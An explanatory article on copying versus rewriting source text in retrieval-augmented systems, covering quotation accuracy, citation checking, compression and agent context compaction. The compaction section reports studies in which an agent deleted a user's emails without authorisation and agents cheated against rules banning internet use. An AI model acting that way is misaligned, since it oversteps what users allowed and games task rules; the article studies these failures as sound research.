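This version was built for a 2025 competition in which teams answered questions about hospital patients using the patients' records. Answers could have at most 75 words, so a model rewrote any that were too long, and the rewritten answers no longer consisted only of quotations.

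The system's overall score of 42.01% is the average of its scores for "factuality" (52.1) and relevance (31.9), not the share of its answers that were correct. In this competition, factuality means citing the sentences that annotators considered essential, and relevance means similarity to reference answers. Of the sentences the system cited, 48.1% were essential, and it found 56.8% of all the essential ones. The organisers' baseline, which used the much larger model Llama-3.3-70B, scored 30.7% overall. Of the sentences it cited, 71.6% were essential, but it found only 21.9% of all the essential ones. A clinician would therefore get far more of the evidence from the quoting system, but also more sentences they didn't need.

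### What an F1 near 50 means

The most detailed test of the extraction step is *ACL-Verbatim*, from May 2026. It applies VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology, and its title includes the phrase "hallucination-free question answering".

To test extractors, the researchers had a language model write search queries based on sections of randomly chosen papers. They paired each of 20 queries with its five best-matching passages, for a total of 100 pairs. Members of the team judged 47 of the passages relevant and highlighted the words that best answered the query. The other 53 contained nothing that an extractor should quote.

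They then compared several language models with a classifier of only 150 million parameters. The classifier had learned from about 21,000 examples labelled by one of those language models, Qwen 3.6 35B. Precision is the percentage of extracted words that the annotators had also highlighted. Recall is the percentage of highlighted words that the system extracted. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

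| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, asked for whole passages | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, asked for whole passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

For every 100 words the annotators highlighted, the classifier returned about 69. Around 45 of these were highlighted words and 24 were not, so it missed the other 55 highlighted words. All 69 words come from real papers, so the answer is free of hallucination in the sense that KR Labs intends. But it leaves out more than half of what the reader needed, which could include an exception or a condition.

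The classifier has the best F1, but it isn't the best choice for every reader. It returned nothing for 60 passages, so it must have missed at least seven of the 47 relevant ones. Mistral Small, when asked for whole passages, returned nothing for only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant passages. But it recovered at least 80% of the text in 65% of the highlighted spans, compared with 37% for the classifier. Someone who wants a short list of quotations that are likely to be relevant would prefer the classifier, while a doctor who must not miss a warning might accept the extra reading that comes with Mistral Small.

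Irrelevant quotations can also mislead. One query was about how many training examples remained after downsampling (discarding some of the data) in research on hate speech. The search returned a passage that was full of figures about a hate-speech dataset but didn't discuss downsampling. Four of the extractors quoted from it anyway. A reader could easily mistake one of these genuine figures for the answer.

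These scores are rough. With only 20 queries, a five-point lead could be due to chance. The task is also subjective, and the researchers did not measure how well annotators agreed. In one relevant passage of 4,700 characters, annotators highlighted a single 92-character sentence, while in another they highlighted about three quarters of the text. Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be choices that other experts would have made.

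### Do models copy exactly when asked to?

The check in step 4 matters only if language models sometimes misquote. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often they do. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of the guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program then searched for the quotation in the section the model had cited, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing, and dash or quotation mark style.

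| Model | Quotations not found in the cited section (%) | Claims with a verified quotation (%) | Claims fully supported by their quotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.9 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.0 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.8 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

The best models copied almost perfectly. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, but about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's failed. Some of the failures may be genuine quotations that the model attributed to the wrong section.

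Guidelines are clean, formal text, and models can do much worse on speech. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) required models to quote parents' concerns from interview transcripts. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations were exact, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. In some of the others, the model may have tidied up what a parent said. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted exactly 95.0% of the time on the same task, so the transcripts did not prevent accurate copying. The test used only ten interviews, but GPT-5.4's results on the two tasks differ enough to suggest that developers should measure misquotation on their own documents.

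A model can also join separate pieces of a source as if they were one passage. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a project in which GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage. GPT-5 succeeded more than 90% of the time, but in one failure it combined text from separate parts of the transcript into what looked like a continuous quotation.

### Exact quotations that support only part of a claim

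The last column of the table shows a bigger problem for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 never misquoted, yet its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant woman should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation mentions the aspirin, the dose and the preeclampsia, but not the 12 weeks.

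Most of the shortfalls involved details like this one. Claude Opus 5 tended to write long sentences, which need more support, but length doesn't explain the whole gap. Among claims of at least 35 words with a verified quotation, the quotations fully supported 28.1% of Claude Opus 5's and 72.1% of GPT-5.4's.

The missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues had another model search for it there, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. This suggests the model mostly wrote from the guidelines but quoted too little of them. Telling models explicitly that the quotations had to support every point in a claim also improved the results for most of them. Even so, a reader who sees only the original quotation can't tell whether the 12 weeks came from the guideline or from the model's memory.

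VerbatimRAG with a fixed template avoids this mismatch by showing only the quotation, without the model's claim. The reader then won't learn about the 12 weeks unless the extractor also finds the sentence that mentions them.

### Matching strings and pointing to passages

The simplest defence against misquotation is *string matching*, in which a program searches the source for the quoted characters and rejects the quotation if they aren't there. Developers have to decide how strict to be. Rejecting a quotation because of a curly apostrophe is too strict, but accepting an ellipsis can let through a serious distortion. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accepted an ellipsis if the pieces around it appeared in the source in the same order. Their rule would accept "The Harwick ferry … would resume service within two weeks", which turns the operator's conditional statement into a promise. Few quotations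 in their test relied on this rule, and a developer could forbid ellipses.

A language model is a poor substitute for string matching when checking quotations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a cited page supports a passage of legal writing. Some passages quoted their source, so part of the test could be checked objectively. In the hard cases with quotations where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. String matching would have caught nearly all of these mistakes, though the 92% is a share of GPT-5's mistakes, not its overall error rate. The models often also claimed that the page "expressly states" the point in question.

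Another approach is to have software copy the quotation directly from the document instead of letting the model generate it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, credits Matt Yeung with an early version called Deterministic Quoting. *RecaLLM* gets a similar result by restricting which tokens the model can produce inside a quotation.

Anthropic's *Citations* feature divides each document into sentences, and the model writes an answer with pointers to the sentences that support it. The software then looks up those sentences and attaches their text, so the model never retypes the cited text and can't change it. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents".

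By default, the model has to cite whole sentences, which also prevents some misleading cuts. If it writes "The ferry will be back within two weeks" and cites the notice's second sentence, a reader who opens the citation will see the condition about repairs. But the model still writes its own sentence freely, so that sentence can be wrong. The citation can also point to a real but irrelevant sentence. Anthropic advises developers who extract data in this way to check that every field has a value and a citation, because the feature doesn't guarantee either.

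The published evidence for the feature is thin. At its launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives in internal tests. One customer, the financial software firm Endex, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two problems, and it doesn't show how often the cited sentences fully supported the model's claims.

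### How useful are quotations to readers?

In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, VerbatimRAG's developers concede that its answers can be choppy and that it doesn't summarise or combine documents. In a human study of seven systems, Worledge and colleagues measured what readers lose because of such limitations.

Five of the systems represent the points on the scale from copying to rewriting, and all five used the same source quotations for each question. The extractive system showed long snippets of the sources. For the other four, GPT-4 wrote an answer made mostly of quotations, then revised that answer into paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google service then searched for supporting sources. The seventh was Google's Gemini, as it worked in August and September 2024.

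Thirty-one paid raters assessed answers to 480 questions. They scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 3 and were timed as they checked whether the citations supported everything in each sentence. As answers became more abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the proportion of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long.

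These headline figures may overstate the trade-off. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average can rise by 200% only if it goes from the lowest possible score to the highest, so the figure presumably comes from rescaled ratings. The ranking of the systems is more informative than the percentages. The largest changes also involve the system that looked for sources after writing, and it is difficult to find support for a finished sentence whether or not its wording is close to a source.

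The next table gives a clearer picture of what rewriting does. The percentages in the third column follow from the study's counts.

| System | Average words per answer | Sentences not fully supported by their citations (%) | Share of those with no citation at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 9.7 | 67.9 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11.3 | 29.0 |
| Entailed | 33 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 23.8 | 42.1 |
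| GPT-4 with sources found afterwards | 34 | 56.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini | 48 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

The share of sentences without full support was only about five percentage points higher in the entailed answers than in the quoted ones. The entailed answers were so much shorter that they had fewer such sentences in total, 115 compared with 134. But these were harder to notice, because only 23 of the 115 lacked a citation, which a reader can see immediately, compared with 91 of the 134 in the quoted answers. The remaining 92 sentences in the entailed answers and 43 in the quoted answers had citations that didn't fully support them.

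Raters examined 1,383 citations in quoted answers and found only three where the quotation misrepresented its source. In one, the answer quoted a web page as stating that in India the "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", but the page was an exam question that listed this as one of several statements for students to assess. The raters checked whether a source supported at least part of a sentence, so the low rate doesn't rule out the subtler faults of context that affect copied summaries.

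Raters took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. They had been told to trust that every quotation was word for word, so they had to consider only its context. Readers of an ordinary chatbot can't safely assume this, and would save the same time only if software had matched the quotations to the source or copied them from it. Entailed answers were shorter, but when every sentence had a citation, a whole entailed answer took at least about as long to check as a quoted one.

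### Different questions, different costs

The disadvantages of quotation depended on what people asked. Worledge and colleagues recorded the faults in quoted answers that scored below the maximum for usefulness. An answer could have more than one fault.

| Kind of question | Most common faults in the less useful quoted answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Google searches | Too long (37.5%); search found no good source (27.5%) |
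| The same kind of search, explained for a third-grader | Unsuitable style (71.8%); too long (43.6%) |
| Questions that combine facts from several sources | Too long (62.5%); evidence without a conclusion (52.5%) |
| Medical advice | Too long (80%) |

For ordinary searches, another quarter of the less useful answers failed because the system quoted the wrong part of a good source. One person asked who plays Jack's mother in the television comedy *30 Rock*. The system quoted an accurate and relevant sentence saying that "she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy", but the actress's name, Elaine Stritch, was in a part of the source it didn't quote.

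Quoted answers were difficult for children because of their vocabulary. One answer about the Episcopal Church used "bicameral" and "synodical", which few eight-year-olds know. Paraphrasing helped, and the entailed version, which compared the church to a big team, helped more.

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to the usefulness of answers that combined several sources. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers both gave each director's nationality but left the reader to compare them. Only the entailed version began with "No". Here, a small amount of reasoning made the answer more useful without going beyond the source.

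Paraphrasing didn't help with medical questions either, because it kept all the detail. Asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the system strung together nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger and putting blood on a test strip. The entailed version covered the main points in four sentences. Worledge and colleagues separately surveyed 200 people and found that they preferred search engines to chatbots for high-stakes questions, partly because they wanted to know where the information came from. Medical answers are therefore among those that people most want to check, but quoting made many of them tediously long.

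Raters in this study judged how useful an answer seemed, and didn't have to know whether it was true. They rated Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, even though its citations fully supported only 15% of its sentences. A fluent answer can therefore score well even when readers have little way to catch its mistakes.

The systems also relied on GPT-4 and a 2024 version of Gemini. No newer study seems to have timed readers across the same range of answers. *Verifiable by Construction* tests much newer models, but its human annotators checked only whether quotations supported claims, not how useful the answers were. A current model would probably choose better quotations, join them more smoothly and miss fewer answers like Elaine Stritch. It still couldn't quote a "No" in answer to the question about the two directors, because neither source compares them.

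## Should a system shorten what a model reads by selecting or by summarising?

A system can also copy or rewrite text before the model answers, when preparing what the model will read. Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, give three reasons for shortening this text: irrelevant passages can mislead a model, key facts are harder to find in a long input, and every extra token takes computing time. A model also has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can take in at once.

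Users are unlikely to notice errors made at this stage. Suppose a passenger with a bicycle asks how to travel while the Harwick ferry is out of service. If the compressor cuts the notice's last sentence to "The council is running a replacement bus", the model will probably recommend the bus. That answer agrees with everything the model read, so a program that checks it against the compressed text will find no error. The passenger sees only the answer, perhaps with a link to the full notice, and can't tell that the model never received the clause about bicycles.

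### How compressors work

Most compressors use one of these methods:

- *Sentence selection* keeps the sentences that seem relevant to the question. RECOMP's extractive version turns the question and each sentence into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and keeps the sentences closest to the question. EXIT has a language model judge each sentence in the context of the whole document. Provence uses a smaller model to label individual tokens as relevant, then keeps or drops whole sentences on that basis.
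- *Token deletion* removes words from within sentences. LLMLingua-2 does this with a small classifier that decides which tokens to keep. Every remaining word comes from the source, but losing a short word like "if" or "not" can reverse the meaning.
- *Generated summaries* put the passages into new words. RECOMP's abstractive version uses a small model trained for this.
- *Hybrids* combine methods. Jin, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, keep the best passages word for word and turn the rest into vectors. Each vector represents a chunk of text but takes up only as much room as one token.

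The way a selector scores sentences matters a great deal. Do, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EnComp*, score a sentence by what the passage would lose without it. Let z(q, P) be a model's estimate of how well passage P answers question q. The value of sentence sᵢ is then:

Δᵢ = z(q, P) − z(q, P without sᵢ)

For the cyclist's question, removing the sentence about the bus should lower the estimate most. Calculating this directly would mean rereading the passage for every sentence, so Do and colleagues calculate it this way only in training. The finished model predicts all the values from a single reading.

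Selection also makes it easier to trace an answer back to its source. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares an extractive compressor that records the source of each piece of text with an LLMLingua-2 set-up that does not record where its tokens came from.

### Comparing selection with summaries

*Relevant but Incomplete* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including an early comparison, *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference* (Jha and colleagues, 2024), to show that results depend on the method, the task and the settings. Newer tests support this conclusion.

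*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares four compressors in a system that searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence. The questions came from HotpotQA, where most answers require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Llama-3-8B wrote all the answers, and only the compressor changed. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

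| Compressor | Exact match | F1 | Words kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 52.5 | 100 |
| RECOMP, extractive | 41.4 | 53.8 | 49 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 34.9 | 46.4 | 19 |
| Summary by a language model | 36.9 | 48.1 | 38 |
| Li and colleagues' sentence selector | 43.3 | 56.5 | 35 |

RECOMP's extractive version beat its abstractive version by 6.5 points, but it also kept more than 2.5 times as many words. The extra text could explain the whole difference, so this comparison doesn't show whether copying is better.

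The last two rows are much closer to a fair test. The selector kept slightly less text than the summary and still scored 6.4 points higher. It also scored higher than the full text, presumably because it removed distracting material. But Li and colleagues designed the selector for this system, and they may have put less work into the summariser. Their selector also can't misquote, because the language model returns only sentence numbers.

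Do and colleagues got the opposite result for RECOMP on the same question set. Their system searched once and fetched 20 passages. The table shows exact-match scores for two answering models.

| Compressor | Text kept (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 31.1 | 38.2 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 1.8 | 28.5 | 33.1 |
| RECOMP, extractive | 12.4 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Provence | 13.8 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
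| EnComp | 13.8 | 33.2 | 38.1 |

Here the summaries did better with about a seventh as much text. They also did better in nine of the ten combinations of five question sets and two answering models. The result probably reversed partly because RECOMP's selector kept half of the text in the earlier test but only an eighth in this one. A crude selector will often include the right sentence if it keeps half of them.

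The three selectors in this table kept almost the same amount of text, but their scores with the smaller model differed by ten points, about twice the difference between RECOMP's two versions. A developer may therefore gain more from a better selector than from switching between selecting and summarising. The selectors were also faster. RECOMP's summaries took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.05 for EnComp, because a summariser has to write its output one token at a time.

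### What survives at equal length

Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compression Is Not One Thing*, compared an ordinary prose summary with a shorthand rewrite of exactly the same length. The shorthand keeps all the names and replaces the words between them with symbols, as in "Barack Obama @born Honolulu". Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both versions, and a smaller model answered questions using them.

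On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four linked facts, the shorthand beat the prose summaries by 11.9 F1 points. The prose summaries contained only about half as many of the names as the shorthand did. There was no clear difference on two easier datasets. But Bei and colleagues let the model write a summary of any length and then cut off the end, which puts prose at a disadvantage. A summary written to fit the limit might have kept more names. The experiment shows that rewriting doesn't have to lose names, but it did not include sentence selection.

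Jin and colleagues compared their hybrid, SARA, with two token-deletion methods at a limit of 512 tokens. On HotpotQA, SARA scored 83.0 F1, against 64.3 for LongLLMLingua, the better of the two. The lead was smaller on questions about long stories, at 55.6 to 50.3. They suggest this is because splitting a story into chunks breaks up the narrative. They had trained SARA's answering model on questions from both datasets, which may account for some of its lead.

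Larger models don't necessarily compress text more faithfully. *When Less is More* (2026) examines 27 set-ups in which one model compresses a text and a second model reconstructs the original from the compressed version. Mid-sized compressors often preserved the source better than larger ones. The larger ones more often replaced a surprising fact with a familiar one, so that a white strawberry became red. They also paraphrased more, and could turn "Alice hit Bob" into "Bob hit Alice".

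### The answering model changes the result

In Do and colleagues' table, EnComp improved the smaller model's score by two points and did not change the larger model's. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied this effect with 20 answering models and 500 HotpotQA questions in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*. Each model answered each question once from all ten paragraphs and once from extracts RECOMP had selected, which were the same for every model.

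The best model scored 31.8 percentage points higher than the worst when both read the full paragraphs, but only 7.8 points higher when they read the extracts. The extracts raised the worst model's score by 23.8 points and lowered the best model's by 0.2. A company that upgrades its answering model but keeps its old compressor could therefore conclude that the upgrade achieved little.

The average score hides a lot of damage. Across all 20 models, compression turned 19.1% of all answers from wrong to right, but it also spoiled 35.7% of the answers that had been right. The average before compression was 33.0%, so the average afterwards should be:

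33.0 + 19.1 − (0.357 × 33.0) ≈ 40.3

The measured average was 40.4%. A developer who saw only the seven-point improvement would not know that more than a third of the correct answers had become wrong.

The gap between the best and worst models shrank in all 13 combinations of question set and compressor that Panthi and Abdelfattah list, whether the compressor selected text or summarised it, but the amount varied widely. On HotpotQA, EXIT preserved 83.6% of the gap and RECOMP's extracts 24.5%, but EXIT raised the average score by only 1.7 points. Testing compressors with a single small answering model, as Li and colleagues do in their main comparison, may therefore make compression look more useful than it would be with a stronger model.

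### When selection loses the connecting fact

Selection is most likely to fail when an answer depends on several sentences. In an example of what Hu and colleagues call *referential dangling*, a compressor kept a passage about Tim DuBois and another placing Southwest City in McDonald County, but dropped the fact that DuBois was born in Southwest City. The model therefore had no way to connect him to the county.

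It happens because most selectors score each piece of text separately and keep the combination with the highest total score that fits the limit. Suppose a user asks who has offered to help pay for the harbour repairs, and the selector has room for two sentences from the newspaper item about Tom Hale and Martin Reed. Its scores might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
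| He has offered to pay half the cost. | 0.9 |
| Tom Hale chairs the harbour authority. | 0.5 |
| Martin Reed runs the ferry company. | 0.4 |
| He opposes the pier repairs. | 0.3 |

The offer and the sentence about Hale have the highest total, 1.4. The correct pair, the offer and the sentence about Reed, scores only 1.3 because the calculation adds no points for keeping a pronoun with the name it refers to. The model will then probably name Hale, as a reader of the copied summary would.

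Hu and colleagues tested six compressors, including LLMLingua-2, on questions that require two linked passages. With 30% of the text left, the compressors kept the answer but lost the fact needed to interpret it in 32% to 60% of cases. This rate rises quickly as compressors keep less text. For one compressor, Beaver, it rose from 6.3% with 70% of the text left to 53.5% with 20% left. Rates should be much lower for questions that a single sentence can answer.

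A stronger answering model doesn't solve the problem. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.5 was 8.8 points less accurate with Beaver's output than with text that contained both necessary passages. Choosing better text helps. When Hu and colleagues restored the missing paragraph in the affected cases and removed irrelevant ones to keep the length the same, accuracy rose by 29 to 34 points. That required human labels showing which paragraphs mattered. A small classifier that looks for missing context without such labels raised overall accuracy on HotpotQA by 4.7 points, while the share of text kept rose only from 30% to 31%.

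A summary can avoid this fault by writing "Martin Reed has offered to pay half the cost". But some questions depend on so much of the source that a summary fails too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a GPT-5 agent summarised its context as it worked. The agent scored 70.5 on a set of research questions and 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

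### Agents that summarise their own history

An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work through a long task. Its history of messages, tool results and decisions can outgrow the context window. Most agent software then has a model summarise the history and continues from the summary. This step is called *compaction*. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that many systems compact well before the window is full, because models perform worse on very long inputs. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) explains that waiting longer preserves more of the history but slows each step. Compacting early interrupts the work more often and risks losing information.

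Once a summary replaces the history, the model no longer has access to anything the summary left out (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Losing an instruction is particularly dangerous because an agent can continue its task without it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those. Having the instruction in context doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction.

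Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different instructions in long conversations, research sessions and tool-using sessions. On average, only 17% survived compaction. LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens, kept almost none. Instructions survived more often if they came near the end of the history or began with "This is an important constraint", but no wording guaranteed it. In real coding sessions, where the instructions came from the original task description, the best compressor kept 28.6%.

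Salle and colleagues found much lower losses in a different set of real coding sessions. They identified 269 instructions from users and judged that 81% survived the next summary. The two studies used different models. Wang and colleagues also built many of their histories by joining separate sessions on similar topics, so the summariser may have treated instructions from early sessions as out of date. Both studies found that instructions about how to work were especially likely to be lost. In Salle and colleagues' sessions, the summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

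Losses also build up over repeated summaries, as they do when models repeatedly rewrite a document. Salle and colleagues had agents recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents that cheated had started doing so before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

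An ordinary test score would not reveal most of these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted the history early or late. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, but cannot recover a lost rule that existed only in the conversation.

### What it costs to keep the exact words

Saving the full history to a file did not improve scores on any of the three sets of tasks that Salle and colleagues tested. Their software wrote the file before each compaction and mentioned it in the summary. On one set, reproducing machine-learning research, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent has no reason to open the file until it detects that something is missing, and reading the file fills up the window again.

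A more selective method is to delete old tool results and keep the rest of the history until a summary becomes unavoidable. On the same research task, this scored about as well as ordinary summarising. Using a small, cheap model to write the summaries was riskier. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

Wang and colleagues got the best results for instructions by storing them in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads each user message and adds any lasting instructions to the list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list contained over 90% of the instructions. They also tested whether a model would follow an instruction by having it choose between two responses, only one of which complied. With the summary alone, the model chose the compliant response about 54% of the time, little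 better than guessing. With the list attached, it did so 93% to 96% of the time.

Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history, and far less when the user had written little. The list takes up space in every later step, though instructions are usually short. It is less clear how well the method protects exact values, because Wang and colleagues' judge checked only whether an instruction's meaning was present. A spending limit of £480 that had become "about £500" might have passed. The list also has to be updated when the user changes an instruction. Someone who says "don't delete anything yet" and later "go ahead" has withdrawn the first instruction, and an agent that kept only the first would wrongly refuse to delete anything.

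## How should a system decide when to copy, paraphrase or reason?

The best point on the scale from copying to free rewriting depends on the request, and Worledge and colleagues recommend different points for different fields. A developer can start by asking what the reader needs from the source.

### Sorting tasks by what they demand

| What the reader needs | Examples | Suitable point on the scale |
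|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Doses, contract terms, quotations | Extractive or quoted |
| Less to read | Meeting minutes, news summaries | Entailed |
| Different language | Translations | Paraphrased |
| Simpler language | Lay summaries | Entailed |
| A conclusion that no single source states | Comparisons, questions about eligibility | Entailed, with the evidence shown |

Exact wording matters when a small change would alter what the reader may do. A tenant who has "30 days from receipt" of a letter has longer to reply than one who has 30 days from its date. The system should quote the whole clause, along with any exceptions and definitions that affect it.

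Copying selected sentences can also shorten a text, but it works badly for meetings. A decision might appear in the transcript as "Fine, let's do that by Friday, then", which readers can't understand without the preceding discussion. Meeting minutes need new sentences that state the decision, the person responsible and the deadline.

Pure extraction can't change the language or register (how formal and difficult the text is), because the words the reader needs aren't in the source. An English notice contains no French sentences, and a paper about "myocardial infarction" may never use the words "heart attack". A translation should keep everything, so each text should entail the other. A lay summary can drop details. If it also explains why a finding matters, the explanation may go beyond the source, and the system should label it as an addition.

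Pure extraction can't draw a conclusion from several sources either. It can only put the evidence side by side, as the quoted answers did when someone asked whether two film directors came from the same country. Worledge and colleagues' definitions allow an entailed sentence, but not a paraphrased one, to condense several steps of reasoning. Extra reasoning is most likely to be worthwhile for questions that need such conclusions.

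Many requests need some combination of copying, paraphrasing and reasoning. A tenant who asks whether they can leave early needs the exact clause, an explanation of it and a conclusion about their own case, so it makes sense to choose a mode for each claim rather than for the whole answer.

### Choosing by expected cost

When a task has conflicting demands, such as explaining a dose to a patient, a developer can estimate the harm from each mode's mistakes and choose the mode with the lowest total:

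expected cost = c_u·U + c_o·O + c_m·M

U is the rate of unsupported claims, O the rate of harmful omissions and M the rate of misreadings, where the text is faithful but the reader takes it to mean something else. Each c measures how serious one mistake of that type is. Evaluators should put each mistake in only one category, or they will count it twice.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to copy or paraphrase in a dosage lookup for nurses and in a lay summary of a drug trial for patients. It gives each unsupported claim a harm score of 100, and each harmful omission or misreading a score of 50. These scores are invented, as are the rates in the table, which are per 1,000 answers.

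| Task and mode | Unsupported claims | Harmful omissions | Misreadings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage lookup, copied | 1 | 12 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Dosage lookup, paraphrased | 10 | 8 | 6 | 1,700 |
| Lay summary, copied | 1 | 40 | 200 | 12,100 |
| Lay summary, paraphrased | 20 | 30 | 50 | 6,000 |

The total in the first row, for example, is (100 × 1) + (50 × 12) + (50 × 10) = 1,200.

Copying is better for the dosage lookup because nurses already understand the original wording. Paraphrasing is better for the lay summary, even though it produces 20 times as many unsupported claims as copying, because so many patients misunderstand the original wording.

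Changing the losses assigned to errors can also change which method is better. For the dosage lookup, copying has a total loss of c_u + 1,100 and paraphrasing has a total loss of 10c_u + 700, where c_u is the loss from an unsupported claim. These are equal when c_u is about 44, so paraphrasing is better if the hospital judges c_u to be lower than that. Nobody can measure c_u precisely, but the hospital only has to decide whether it is above or below 44.

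The rates are also hard to estimate when mistakes are rare. If a developer checks 300 answers and finds no unsupported claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per 1,000, the invented rate for paraphrased doses. A test this size might therefore not distinguish the two modes.

A system can also show the exact dose with a plain explanation underneath. The developer should test this as a separate mode because some patients will read only the explanation.

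### Quoting before writing

In *quote-first prompting*, the developer tells the model to copy out the relevant passages and then answer only from those. This narrows what the model draws on, if it follows the instruction. Software can also check the quotations against the source.

In "Attribute first, then generate", a 2024 method from Slobodkin and colleagues, the model picks spans from the sources, sorts them into a group for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. The spans also serve as the sentence's citations, so the system doesn't have to look for support afterwards.

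Worledge and colleagues built most of their systems in a similar order, quoting first and rewriting afterwards. For questions that didn't come with source text, they collected the top 50 Google results, cut them into snippets of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant. GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer ten times for each question, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. GPT-4 then revised that answer into the more abstractive versions without access to the snippets. The researchers used another prompt to match each new sentence to the quotations that supported it.

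Sentences in the entailed answers lacked full support about a quarter as often as sentences that GPT-4 wrote from memory, with sources found afterwards. This suggests that finding the evidence first helps a lot, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because GPT-4 had no sources when it wrote from memory. A fairer test would give both systems the same sources and vary only the point at which they cite them.

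Hiding the snippets during revision stops the model from bringing in unrelated material, but also from restoring a condition that the quotations left out. The quotations averaged 14.5 words, while the operator's promise in the ferry notice takes 20, with the condition in the second half.

Selecting text before writing can also leave out too much. People rated Yuan and Zhang's extract-then-write summaries lowest for completeness among the five methods they assessed.

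Newer work has similar strengths and limits. In *GenerationPrograms*, extracting before writing was almost as faithful as extraction alone, but *Verifiable by Construction* found that even exact quotations often support only part of a claim. A system that quotes first still needs to check whether the quotations support everything in the finished sentence.

### One notice through a mixed pipeline

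Suppose a passenger who cycles to work asks whether they can still get across with their bike, how often the replacement bus runs and when the Harwick ferry will resume. A mixed pipeline could answer from the notice in six steps, each of which can introduce a new error.

1. *Select the evidence.* The system keeps the sentences about the closure, the operator's promise and the bus, and drops the one about 400 weekday passengers. The new risk is omission. If the system drops the sentence about the bus here, the model that writes the answer will never see it.

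2. *Keep the context.* The system adds the notice's publication date and records that "it" in the second sentence means the operator. The new risk is a wrong label, which the model will treat as part of the source.

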